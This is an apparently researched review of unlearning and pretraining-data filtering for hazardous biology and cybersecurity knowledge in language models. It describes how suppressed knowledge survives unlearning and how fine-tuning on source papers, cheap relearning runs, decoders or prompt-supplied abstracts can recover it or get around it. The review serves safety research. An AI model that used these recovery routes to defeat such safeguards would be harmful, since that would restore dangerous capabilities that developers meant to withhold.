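In some models, cybersecurity text disturbs the activations so that the later layers can't compute the answer properly. Other text doesn't have this effect. Shone and Dunlap call this "backdoor"-like, after the term for a behavior that training has tied to a particular trigger in the input. The methods that looked most successful on the letter test worked this way. RMU's loss directly rewards such a disturbance. Such a trigger would also produce the scores developers hope for, low on WMDP and normal on everything else.

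Other models seem to compute the right answer in the middle layers and then suppress it shortly before the output. Shone and Dunlap found this after unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR (a method meant to make safeguards survive further training). Certain neurons that had been active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times as active, and hundreds of times as active in the TAR models. The late suppression is unsurprising for the first three methods because their losses depend only on the model's output probabilities, so a change near the output is enough to satisfy them.

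Each tested model has about 460,000 neurons. In several of them, undoing the changes to a few dozen neurons, roughly one in 10,000, made some of the right answers rank first again.

Those few dozen neurons were probably interfering with answers stored elsewhere. If the neurons had stored the answers, the researchers would have put the knowledge back themselves. But the companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), found that a model usually gets a fact wrong only after researchers change many neurons. For 15 of the 18 facts tested, the number was between 44 and 273, according to 凤凰网, so a few dozen neurons could hardly hold the answers to many unrelated questions. Still, the repair worked only for some answers in some of the models, and it can't show what happened to the rest.

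### What happened in the other nine models

Nine of the 23 models ranked the right answer first on at most half of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Unlearning may have removed the knowledge, damaged the models, or hidden the answers in a way that the new test also missed.

At least a few of the nine models probably still contained answers they didn't give. In models unlearned with two methods, K-FADE and CUT, questions about cybersecurity shifted the activations in a common direction. These models ranked the right answer first only 32 to 47 percent of the time, which would put them among the nine. When the researchers cancelled the shift, the figure rose to between 72 and 84 percent. They applied the same correction to every question, so the correction itself probably didn't supply hundreds of separate answers. An online post, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned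 models*, considers whether the general tendency to refuse that developers train into chatbots could also hide answers.

The others may have been damaged. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) compared several methods on the same cybersecurity questions and on MMLU, where guessing also scores about 25 percent.

| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
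|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7% | 57.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Gradient difference | 24.6% | 25.5% |
| NPO | 24.9% | 25.8% |
| RMU | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| The paper's own method (NSRU) | 27.7% | 57.5% |

Four of the methods reached chance on the hazardous questions by reducing the model to chance on everything. The gradient ascent and RMU models had identical scores, as they would if both gave the same letter to every question. RMU has done much less harm in other experiments, so the damage here is probably partly due to the settings. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) also found that gradient ascent brought WMDP scores close to guessing and substantially lowered MMLU scores.

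NSRU's scores look nearly ideal, but they could result from either removing the knowledge or hiding it. Hiding is more likely because the method trains the model to give chosen safe responses to forget-set questions.

Real removal is harder to describe. When the researchers in the companion study interfered with the neurons that help a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead of Gabriel García Márquez. A model that has lost a fact may well behave like this, giving another answer that fits the question. But the researchers also found that models recall facts through several paths, so a wrong answer could mean that only some of them are gone.

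The same work shows why it would be difficult to remove hazardous knowledge without damaging harmless knowledge. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the word "John" both when the question is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. A developer who deleted the neuron to weaken the model's knowledge of hacking tools would also weaken its recall of the Bible.

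A low ranking score alone does not show that knowledge was removed from any of the nine models. To count as cases of removal, the models would also have to keep their general abilities and pass a retraining test like Deeb and Roger's, in which models recovered 88 percent of their pre-unlearning accuracy. Established methods had near-chance localization precision in *LACUNA*, which is another reason to doubt that many of the nine would pass.

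### Restoring features in image classifiers

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (February 2026) tried to measure whether unlearning suppresses information or deletes it. They worked with vision transformers, which classify images, so their results don't carry over directly to language models. They took a model pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained it further on two sets of pictures with ten classes each. They then used 12 methods to make it forget one class from each set, birds from one and gas pumps from the other.

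The researchers looked inside the models with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They picked the 20 or 40 features that best indicated the class to be forgotten. Switching these off in the original model lowered its accuracy on that class by 83 to 99 points and changed its accuracy on the other classes by less than 1 point, which showed that the model used these features.

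Next, they adjusted those features in each unlearned model while it looked at a picture from the forgotten class:

new value = unlearned value + α × (original value − unlearned value)

The researchers counted the information as suppressed if the later layers then recognized the class again, and as deleted otherwise. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class for some of the methods, using the best result from the three layers tested.

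| Method | Birds, before | Birds, restored | Gas pumps, before | Gas pumps, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on random labels | 0% | 100% | 0% | 99.8% |
| SalUn | 0% | 96.3% | 0% | 100% |
| L1-Sparse | 0% | 99.4% | 0% | 96.9% |
| Bad-T | 9.5% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 7.4% |
| EU-K | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Retraining without the class | 0% | 99.6% | 0% | 99.0% |

Eight of the 12 methods exceeded 80 percent on both classes in at least one layer. Only EU-K, which resets some layers, stayed at zero in every layer. Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress what they are supposed to delete.

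The last row of the table is a problem for that conclusion, because the model retrained without the forgotten class should have passed the test easily but failed as badly as the weakest methods. Jang and colleagues explain that the retrained model started from the pretrained one and inherited its features. This is plausible, since a model pretrained on so many photographs has certainly seen birds. It means that the retrained model can't stand in for one that never saw the class, and that leaving material out of the last stage of training doesn't remove what a model learned earlier.

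But the test may also overstate what the unlearned model retains. The researchers set α to 10. If a feature had a value of 2 in the original model and 0.5 in the unlearned one, the formula gives 15.5, almost eight times the original value. The added signal comes from the original model, which still recognizes birds, so a high score shows mainly that the later layers still respond to bird features. It doesn't show that the unlearned model can produce those features itself.

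The formula can also err in the other direction, indicating deletion when the model has kept everything. This would happen if unlearning left the features unchanged and blocked the answer only in later layers, because the difference in the formula would be zero and the adjustment would do nothing. It could explain EU-K's perfect result if the layers it reset all came after the ones tested. The study is good evidence that a largely intact model can have zero accuracy on a class, but much weaker evidence for its ranking of the methods.

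### Traces that a classifier can detect

Researchers can also test for surviving information without putting anything back into the model. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* trained simple classifiers called probes to tell from a language model's activations whether it was reading a memorized passage or a paraphrase in the same style. A probe trained on a single passage and its paraphrase can succeed just by recognizing words, so in the main experiments the researchers trained each probe on several passages and tested it on another. In a small transformer that had memorized one sentence, a probe still classified every example correctly after each of five published unlearning methods. That probe could not be tested on a second memorized passage, so it may only have recognized the words. However, four of the methods showed the same pattern in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model.

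The Pythia result suggests that the methods left a trace of memorization, but it doesn't show that anyone could recover the text from it. The researchers also tested the same Pythia model before unlearning, removing from its activations the direction that the probe relied on. The probe lost most of its advantage at that layer, but the model still recited the text, so the trace and the recitation depend on partly different things. Some of the signal is also unrelated to memory. The researchers measured how much better a probe separated memorized passages from paraphrases than it separated two sets of paraphrases. This advantage averaged 0.323 in the trained Pythia model and 0.188 in an untrained copy with random weights.

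Probes can also make unlearning look more successful than it is. With two equally common classes, a probe that detects nothing about the class is right half the time. A probe that is always wrong is fully informative, because reversing its answers makes them all correct. The paper's own unlearning method sometimes pushed probe accuracy below one half, and an auditor who looked only at the low number would wrongly report that the trace was gone.

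*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) comes closer to showing that content survives unlearning. Its researchers trained decoders to turn an unlearned model's activations back into text. One test used 100 articles from MUSE-News, a benchmark for unlearning news stories. The unlearned models reproduced almost none of the wording when given the opening of an article, but the decoders recovered a significant amount of it from several layers. The decoders also recovered substantial hazardous content on WMDP's biology questions, rewritten without answer options. A decoder may guess some of the content from the article's opening or the question, so the most useful comparison would be with what it recovers from a model never trained on the material.

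## Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

Training a reference model that has never seen the facts in question is usually too expensive when those facts were learned in pretraining, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained close substitutes from scratch in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed documents that seemed to contain the kind of biology covered by the WMDP benchmark, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. These models scored close to chance on the stricter of two versions of the test. Further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material didn't bring them up to the level of a matching model trained on unfiltered data.

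The researchers came from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Their pretraining runs used a computing contract worth $476,000, which helps explain why so few unlearning studies have included such a comparison.

### A word list, then a classifier

The first stage of the filter searches for technical terms, which takes little enough compute to run on more than 400 million documents. WMDP comes with 24,453 scientific papers that researchers use as a forget set for biology. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model pick out specialist terms from 15,231 of these papers and check that each was relevant to biological risk. They dropped terms that appeared mostly in papers on general biology, leaving 6,178. About 91 percent of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data.

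A word list alone can't separate laboratory protocols from health leaflets that use the same terms. Documents with two or more listed terms could therefore go to a small classifier, which the researchers had trained on 198,184 labelled documents. In the paper's illustration, the classifier clears a sentence telling people to cover their coughs so that pathogens don't spread. The researchers had it remove any document it rated more than about 1 percent likely to contain the unwanted knowledge. The word list and classifier together added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

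The main experiments compared two versions of the filter. The strong filter used only the word list and discarded every document it flagged. This removed 8.42 percent of documents in the main part of training and 9.36 percent in the final phase, which covered 50 billion tokens and contained more scientific papers and practice questions. The weak filter was the same in the main part but added the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96 percent. The researchers replaced the removed documents with other text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

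### What the filtered models knew

Many of WMDP's biology questions can be answered correctly from the options alone. Always choosing the longest option scores 46 percent, and three other language models all answered 405 of the questions correctly without seeing the question text. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those 405 from their multiple-choice test. In a second test, they hid the options and, like Shone and Dunlap, compared the probabilities of full answers. Random guessing scores about 25 percent on both tests.

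| Filter | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, full answers | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Weak | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| Strong | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |

The filters had little effect on general ability. They removed nearly all of the models' advantage over guessing on full answers, but only about half of it on multiple choice. The other half remained either because the models could rule out some options with ordinary biology or because they had learned something from documents the filters missed.

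Many of Shone and Dunlap's unlearned models showed the reverse pattern, in which full answers revealed knowledge that the letter test missed. A model that lacks a fact should do badly on full answers, as the filtered models did. The comparison is loose because the subjects and models differ and even the unfiltered biology model scored only 36 percent on full answers.

Filtering might also have lowered scores by removing examples of exam questions. To check, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one further on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after applying the word list to those documents. Both models improved by about 2 points on WMDP, so unfamiliarity with the format can't explain the gap between their scores.

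### Teaching the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers apply after pretraining. Like RMU, it disrupts a model's activations on harmful text. Before any tampering, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on full answers.

The difference appeared when the researchers trained the models on WMDP's biology papers, which experts had used to write its questions. The training ran for 10,000 steps and covered 305 million tokens. None of the similar tests they surveyed had run for more than 3,000 steps. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of the work, reports that circuit breaking failed after only a little of this training, and scores returned to the unfiltered model's level. The filtered models improved too, but they still scored noticeably lower at the end.

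When trained on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the circuit-broken models quickly regained their scores on the biology questions, while the filtered models didn't improve at all. Since the same articles taught the filtered models nothing useful for the test, the articles must have restored access to knowledge that the circuit-broken models already had. However, Dang and colleagues' tests with Wikipedia showed that unrelated text doesn't expose every kind of suppression.

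Filtered models provide a control that most relearning tests lack. They show how fast a model learns the answers in retraining when the knowledge is largely absent, which helps to answer Feng and colleagues' objection to such tests. After thousands of steps of retraining on the source papers, the filtered models were still behind unfiltered models. The RMU model that Feng and colleagues cite regained nearly all its lost accuracy after very little retraining, which is hard to explain unless most of the knowledge had survived.

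A filtered model is still only an approximation of one that lacks just the hazardous facts. The word list also removed a lot of harmless virology, and a model without that background may learn the rest more slowly. Any hazardous documents that slipped through would speed that learning up. O'Brien and colleagues have released the models, so other researchers can run the same tests on them as on unlearned models.

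Resistance to 300 million tokens of training isn't much of a safeguard, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. Anyone able to train a model for 100 steps can probably manage several thousand more. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of one such run at about $50. They say this much training is enough to recover the lost performance, which doesn't match EleutherAI's account, so $50 is better read as the cost of the attack that O'Brien and colleagues tried than of a full recovery.

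O'Brien and colleagues expect a lack of data to limit attackers more than a lack of computing power. Even WMDP's fairly harmless material was expensive to produce, and a collection of dangerous material might be harder to assemble. Nobody has measured how good that collection would need to be.

The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false biology to the training data. They had another model rewrite the WMDP papers with wrong facts. One version changed the papers subtly, and the other changed them so heavily that the result was close to nonsense. Neither version clearly improved on filtering alone, and on several tests the false documents raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the models learned enough of the vocabulary to guess better.

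### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use hazardous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of WMDP's biology papers, then tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they had it.

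This matters more as models gain access to search engines and other tools. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can look up the information could also read it without a model, so the extra help may be small. Their argument is reasonable for a single fact in an abstract, but weaker for a task that requires understanding and combining many technical papers, which a capable model might do much better than a novice.

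Circuit breaking did better here because it disrupts the model's processing of the subject even when the answer is in the prompt. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection across the attacks tested. But no combination withstood an attacker who trained the model on the biology papers and then supplied the abstract.

The same weakness could be useful for a model that runs on a company's own servers, because the company could filter the training data and give only trusted users access to a database of the removed material.

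### Useful text lost and harmful text missed

The word list, which included the term "bioinformatics", removed a lot of harmless text. In a test on labelled documents that included web pages, only 44 percent of the documents it flagged contained the unwanted knowledge. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that this is hard to avoid with keywords because hazardous and harmless science share many terms and concepts.

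In the same test, the list caught 98 percent of the documents it should have, but the test couldn't detect web pages that the list had missed, because the labelled web pages came from among those it had already flagged. The other documents were mostly scientific papers from WMDP and rewritten versions of them. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the filters' accuracy on the actual training data, since labelling enough of it would be a huge job. The low scores on full answers are better evidence that the filters caught most of what mattered.

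Filtering also seems to work better on some targets than others. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another team, one trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model resisted harmful fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one and was easier to mislead with examples in the prompt. O'Brien's team suggests that filtering works against precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not against tendencies that require no special information, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly distinguishes broad fields of knowledge from narrower behaviors.

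All of this evidence comes from models that are weak by current standards. The unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model correctly answered 53 percent of the full set of WMDP biology questions, compared with 72 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly larger model from 2024. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50 percent, and they didn't turn any of the models into chatbots.

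### Filtering single tokens

A document about farming might contain two sentences on treating an infection. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep those sentences or discard the entire document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (January 2026), Rathi and Radford tried filtering individual tokens instead. They were motivated partly by GPT-2, which learned some French from scattered phrases even though its developers had tried to train it only on English documents.

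Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. To label the text, they ran it through a sparse autoencoder, a network that finds features, and picked out about 600 features related to medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these, or if it activated one and was next to a token already labelled medical. The second rule helps catch whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter". They then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels, because running the original model over all the training text would have taken too much compute.

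The experiments used two versions of the filter. With loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. With removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never sees the original token. Both versions keep the rest of the document in the training data.

For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering. Rathi and Radford express its strength as

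slowdown = (compute used to train the filtered model) / (compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well)

The slowdown is the compute used to train a filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to match it on medical text. Document filtering produced a slowdown of about 30 in the largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters. Token removal produced a slowdown of more than 7,000. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

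The figure of 7,000 probably involves some extrapolation. The smallest model had 61 million parameters, and training text grew in proportion to model size, so the largest model must have used roughly 900 times as much compute. An unfiltered model with a 7,000th of the largest model's compute would be smaller than any in the series. The models' answers still show that the effect was large. After token filtering, the 1.8-billion-parameter models scored around chance on two medical exams, and one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

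Token removal also made it easier to train the model to refuse medical questions. It refused about twice as many as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other requests. A model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered models learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is enough to refuse a whole subject. The filtered models were worse at distinguishing between two branches of medicine.

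### How much retraining undoes a filter

Rathi and Radford also trained the models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. By this measure, document filtering was much less robust than in *Deep Ignorance*. In the largest models, undoing document filtering took only about 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, while undoing token removal took 13 times as many.

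In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi ran a similar comparison and added their own method. They removed medical documents from the training data, then used some of the removed documents for occasional gradient ascent steps during pretraining. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on papers of the same kind. In this study, the RMU model had also trained on filtered documents.

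| Method | 113M parameters | 521M parameters | 1B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent | 0.39 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

In *DETER*, retraining on about 100,000 tokens undid document filtering in the largest model, compared with the 300 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' test. The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The unfiltered model in *DETER* had learned its medicine from educational web pages, while the retraining used medical papers, so a filtered model could close much of the gap just by learning how such papers are written. Answering questions about particular facts is a harder test and more relevant to misuse.

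In the largest model, gradient ascent held up about 20 times as long as document filtering alone, with little effect on general text. This is much better than the method's usual results after pretraining, when it tends to severely damage the model. But 2 million tokens is still a small amount of text, and the experiments did not test models larger than 1 billion parameters.

Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering had similar strengths and weaknesses in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made models with up to 3 billion parameters worse at predictions about viruses but hardly affected their other predictions. The effect grew with model size. Further training on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost performance and cost at most about $80 in computing time. The researchers already had those sequences, so they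 did not face the shortage of data that O'Brien and colleagues count on for protection.

### Whether a more capable model could fill the gap

Filtering worked better on larger models in both sets of experiments, but Rathi and Radford worry that this trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past the filter, appear in a prompt, or turn up through a search tool. Rathi and Radford call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters. They expect filtering to help even if the trend reverses, because a model without the background knowledge would have to reason at length about a dangerous task, giving monitoring systems more chances to detect it.

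A capable model might also work out missing information from harmless text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an open question and cites studies in which language models inferred general knowledge from separate pieces of information in their training data. If a model can do this with a hazardous fact, it could reconstruct the fact even if a filter had removed every document stating it. The published filtering experiments can't settle the question because their models were too small to do much reasoning of this kind.

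Filtering also depends on accurate labels. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering noticeably less effective, although a stricter threshold could compensate, with some loss of other abilities. Some researchers use training methods that tolerate imperfect labels.

### What developers say they do

Several large developers say that they filter harmful material from pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues cite documents from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and complain that none gives precise details of what and how much the company removed, or how it judged the result.

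Anthropic has published the most informative account, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained pairs of models, one with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one without it. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. They call this a 33 percent reduction because guessing would score 25 percent, and the models' margin above that fell from 8.7 to 5.8 points. Scores on general knowledge, science, code and prose didn't drop significantly. The paper describes an experiment and doesn't say whether Anthropic's released models use the filter.

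The Anthropic team also found that a classifier's test scores can be misleading. Their most accurate classifier was a prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which needed too much compute to run on all the training text. They used it only to double-check documents flagged by a classifier that needed less compute. The model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained with no filtering. They suspect that the artificial documents used to test the classifiers differed too much from real training text. They didn't test whether further training would restore the lost knowledge.

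According to EleutherAI, OpenAI also reports filtering for safety in its model card for gpt-oss, a pair of models with public weights. Casper and colleagues write that a 2025 study by Wallace and colleagues found this filtering ineffective. They add that model cards often leave out how much data the developer removed, which makes it hard to tell why one filter works and another doesn't.

Other developers filter mainly for different reasons. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, describes removing personal data and sexual content, and removing duplicate text to reduce memorization. It leaves filters for individual harms to future models. Developers of biological models have gone further. Maiwald and colleagues report that Evo 2, which models DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and that the protein model ESM3-open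 was trained without a large set of viral proteins. ESM3-open's developers found that the omission substantially worsened its predictions about mutations in viral proteins but had little effect on those for other proteins.

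## Confining knowledge to parameters that can be deleted

A filter has to catch hazardous text before training, because anything it misses can change every weight in the model. Some researchers instead train on the hazardous text but steer what the model learns from it into a small set of weights, which they delete or switch off afterwards. They have applied this to repeated passages, single sources and whole subjects such as biology. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, the results were close to those of filtering, and in smaller models they were better when many labels were missing.

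### Neurons that collect memorized detail

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) first tried a simple version of this idea, which failed. They trained a small model on 20,000 children's stories plus 100 others repeated 128 times each. Training on the repeated stories updated only a reserved group of feed-forward neurons, and training on the rest updated only the other feed-forward neurons. Those other neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories, so the model predicted new stories worse than an ordinary model did. Deleting the reserved neurons made its predictions even worse, and the damage was greater the longer the model had trained. The reserved neurons had been active while the rest of the model was learning, so the rest had come to depend on them.

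In the design that worked, 70 percent of the neurons are shared, and every document can change them. The other 30 percent form a pool of "memorization sinks". Each document's ID determines a random-looking 30 percent of the pool, and those are the only sinks active whenever the document appears in training. After training, the researchers switch off the whole pool.

The design relies on forgetting, so nobody has to mark which details are memorized. Every document reinforces grammar and common words, so these build up in the shared neurons. A detail from one story isn't reinforced by other documents. Each of them changes the shared neurons and tends to erase the detail there, but only about three in ten disturb a given sink. The sinks therefore retain the detail better, and once the model can use them to predict the story well, the story's loss is too low to change the shared neurons much.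 This fits the evidence from *Don't Forget!* that models need constant repetition to keep frequently repeated passages.

Switching off the sinks raised the small model's loss on the repeated stories from almost zero to about two thirds of the loss of a model that hadn't memorized them. It still predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model. The researchers then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on mostly general text, with some repeated stories mixed in. Switching off the sinks in these models closed at least half of the gap between their loss on repeated stories and on new ones. They also predicted new stories about as well as or better than models that had seen each story only once, so they kept the benefit of the repetition.

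However, up to half of the gap remained. That part of the memorization must be in the shared neurons, so deleting the sinks can't remove it. The researchers also didn't test whether someone could recover the stories with unusual prompts or further training.

The method failed when half of the repetitions had the wrong ID, though it still worked when 10 percent did. This could be a problem in practice, because copies of an article on different websites often differ slightly, and someone would have to match them up first. Isolation also failed when each document activated 70 percent of the pool, probably because too many other documents then disturbed each sink.

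### Giving every source its own neurons

Switching off the whole pool removes memorized detail from every document. A developer who receives a complaint from one publisher needs to remove only the detail from that publisher's documents. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) tied each set of sinks to a source. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles, with 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks in each layer. Each article used 100 sinks, determined by its title.

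To unlearn an article, the researchers ran the model with the sinks of the most similar article instead. The model lost the facts that appeared only in the unlearned article and kept those that also appeared elsewhere, much like a model retrained without that article. With gradient ascent and NPO, the model lost facts from similar articles about as fast as those the researchers wanted to remove.

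Another experiment compared a model trained on web text and the seven *Harry Potter* books with one trained on the web text alone. With the books' sinks turned off, the first model relearned passages from the books at about the same rate as the second learned them. This is good evidence that the shared weights held little of the books. In contrast, ten steps of retraining were enough to undo NPO.

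The sinks were still in the model, though, because Ghosal and colleagues switched them off rather than deleting them. Permanent deletion would affect other articles, since any two articles share about one sink in each layer. Deleting one article's sinks would remove about 1.25 percent of every other article's sinks, and deleting the sinks of 100 articles would remove roughly 70 percent of the pool.

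### Which weights each example can change

Hazardous knowledge doesn't come from a fixed list of sources, and developers can't expect to label every document that contains it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, designed selective gradient masking (SGTM) to cope with missing labels. It is a form of gradient routing, an approach from 2024 that controls which weights each training example can change. (*LACUNA* used similar masks to put personal details in known weights.)

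Before training, the researchers reserve a small part of every layer for the subject they want to remove. In their largest model, this part was 1 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons. The label of each training example then determines how the model learns from it.

| Training example | Designated weights while the model reads it | Weights it can change |
|---|---|---|
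| Labelled as the unwanted subject | On | Designated weights only |
| Labelled as other text | Off | All the others |
| Unlabelled | On | All |

For an example labelled as the unwanted subject, the researchers compute the gradient for every weight, then set it to zero outside the designated part. For an example labelled as other text, they set the designated weights to zero while the model makes its predictions. This trains the rest of the model to work without them, which should prevent the dependence that spoiled the first attempt in *Memorization Sinks*. Unlabelled text trains the model normally. After training, the researchers set the designated weights to zero permanently.

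The earlier form of gradient routing blocked gradients during backpropagation, which also distorted the updates to weights that were supposed to be trained. SGTM computes the full gradient before discarding the unwanted part. When Shilov and colleagues used the earlier method to remove biology from a model, it performed only about as well as one trained on filtered data for a fifth as long.

### Why unlabelled text follows labelled text

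An unlabelled article about the unwanted subject can change every weight in the model, yet most of what the model learns from it seems to end up in the designated part. Researchers call this absorption. It probably happens because labelled examples make the designated weights useful for the subject early in training. When an unlabelled article on the same subject appears, those weights already contribute to the predictions, so changing them effectively reduces the remaining error. Each change makes them more useful for the subject, so the next unlabelled article affects them more strongly.

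To test this, the researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They then measured the gradients that new text produced with all the masks off. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish text mostly affected the designated part and English text mostly affected the rest. But the weights outside the designated part received updates of similar size from both languages, so gradient size can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that gradient direction matters too.

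They measured how much Spanish escaped into the rest of the model as

leakage = (Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in training)

In one run, 20 percent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.7 percent. A filter that missed the same text would by definition have a leakage of 100 percent. Leakage in the 64-million-parameter model stayed at or below 2 percent even with 40 percent of the Spanish unlabelled, and larger models leaked less than smaller ones.

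Unlabelled text might be much harder to separate in virology than in languages, because dangerous and harmless virology share most of their vocabulary, while Spanish and English share little. The leakage figures may also be too low, because deleting weights can make the correct words extremely improbable, which raises the loss even if the model retains some knowledge. The researchers corrected for this in their other experiments but not in this one.

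### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The most realistic test of SGTM used a 254-million-parameter model trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, and biology articles made up 3.7 percent of the text. The researchers treated 90 percent of the non-biology articles as unlabelled. They compared SGTM with a weak filter that removed only the biology articles and a strict filter that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

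They expressed the results as

compute penalty = 1 − (compute an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss) / (compute used to train the ordinary model)

A penalty of 99 percent on biology means that an ordinary model would predict biology text equally well after 1 percent of its training.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
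| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5–6% |

The filtered models did better than the ordinary model on general subjects because they trained on more general text to replace what the filter removed. SGTM made training on general subjects about 6 percent less efficient (the paper also gives the figure as 5 percent).

SGTM's model trained on the medical and chemical articles that the strict filter discarded, but it was worse at biology than the strictly filtered model. This suggests that the biology in those articles went into the designated parameters even though the articles had no biology label. Some medicine and chemistry seems to have gone with it, since the penalty on related subjects was 38 percent, compared with 7 percent for the weak filter. A developer who needs a model that is good at medicine might reasonably prefer the weak filter.

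The researchers then retrained the models on an equal mix of biology and other text until each model predicted biology text as well as the ordinary model did. The table shows how much biology text this took.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, and relearning the subject after SGTM took two thirds as much biology text. These numbers are useful only for comparing methods within the experiment, because undoing document filtering took far less text in *DETER*.

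Shilov and colleagues checked whether general damage explained SGTM's slow relearning by retraining filtered models they had stopped early, when their loss on general subjects roughly matched SGTM's. SGTM took about as long to recover biology as the weakly filtered model, but its loss fell faster at first, which suggests that deletion had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

All of these results measure how well a model predicts text. The models were too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP, so the experiment doesn't show whether SGTM would stop a model from answering hazardous questions.

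### Modules that a developer can switch on and off

Some users have good reasons to need the removed knowledge. Anthropic gives the example of a vetted biosecurity laboratory that needs a model able to discuss advanced virology. With filtering, the developer would have to train a second model. SGTM could in principle provide both versions from one training run, but in the Wikipedia experiment the model was poor at biology even before deletion, with a penalty of 85 percent. Looser masking reduced this penalty to 30 percent, but it also weakened the penalty after deletion, to 88 percent.

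*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method that adds a small removable module for each subject to the feed-forward block in every layer. The paper's main 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized or private code.

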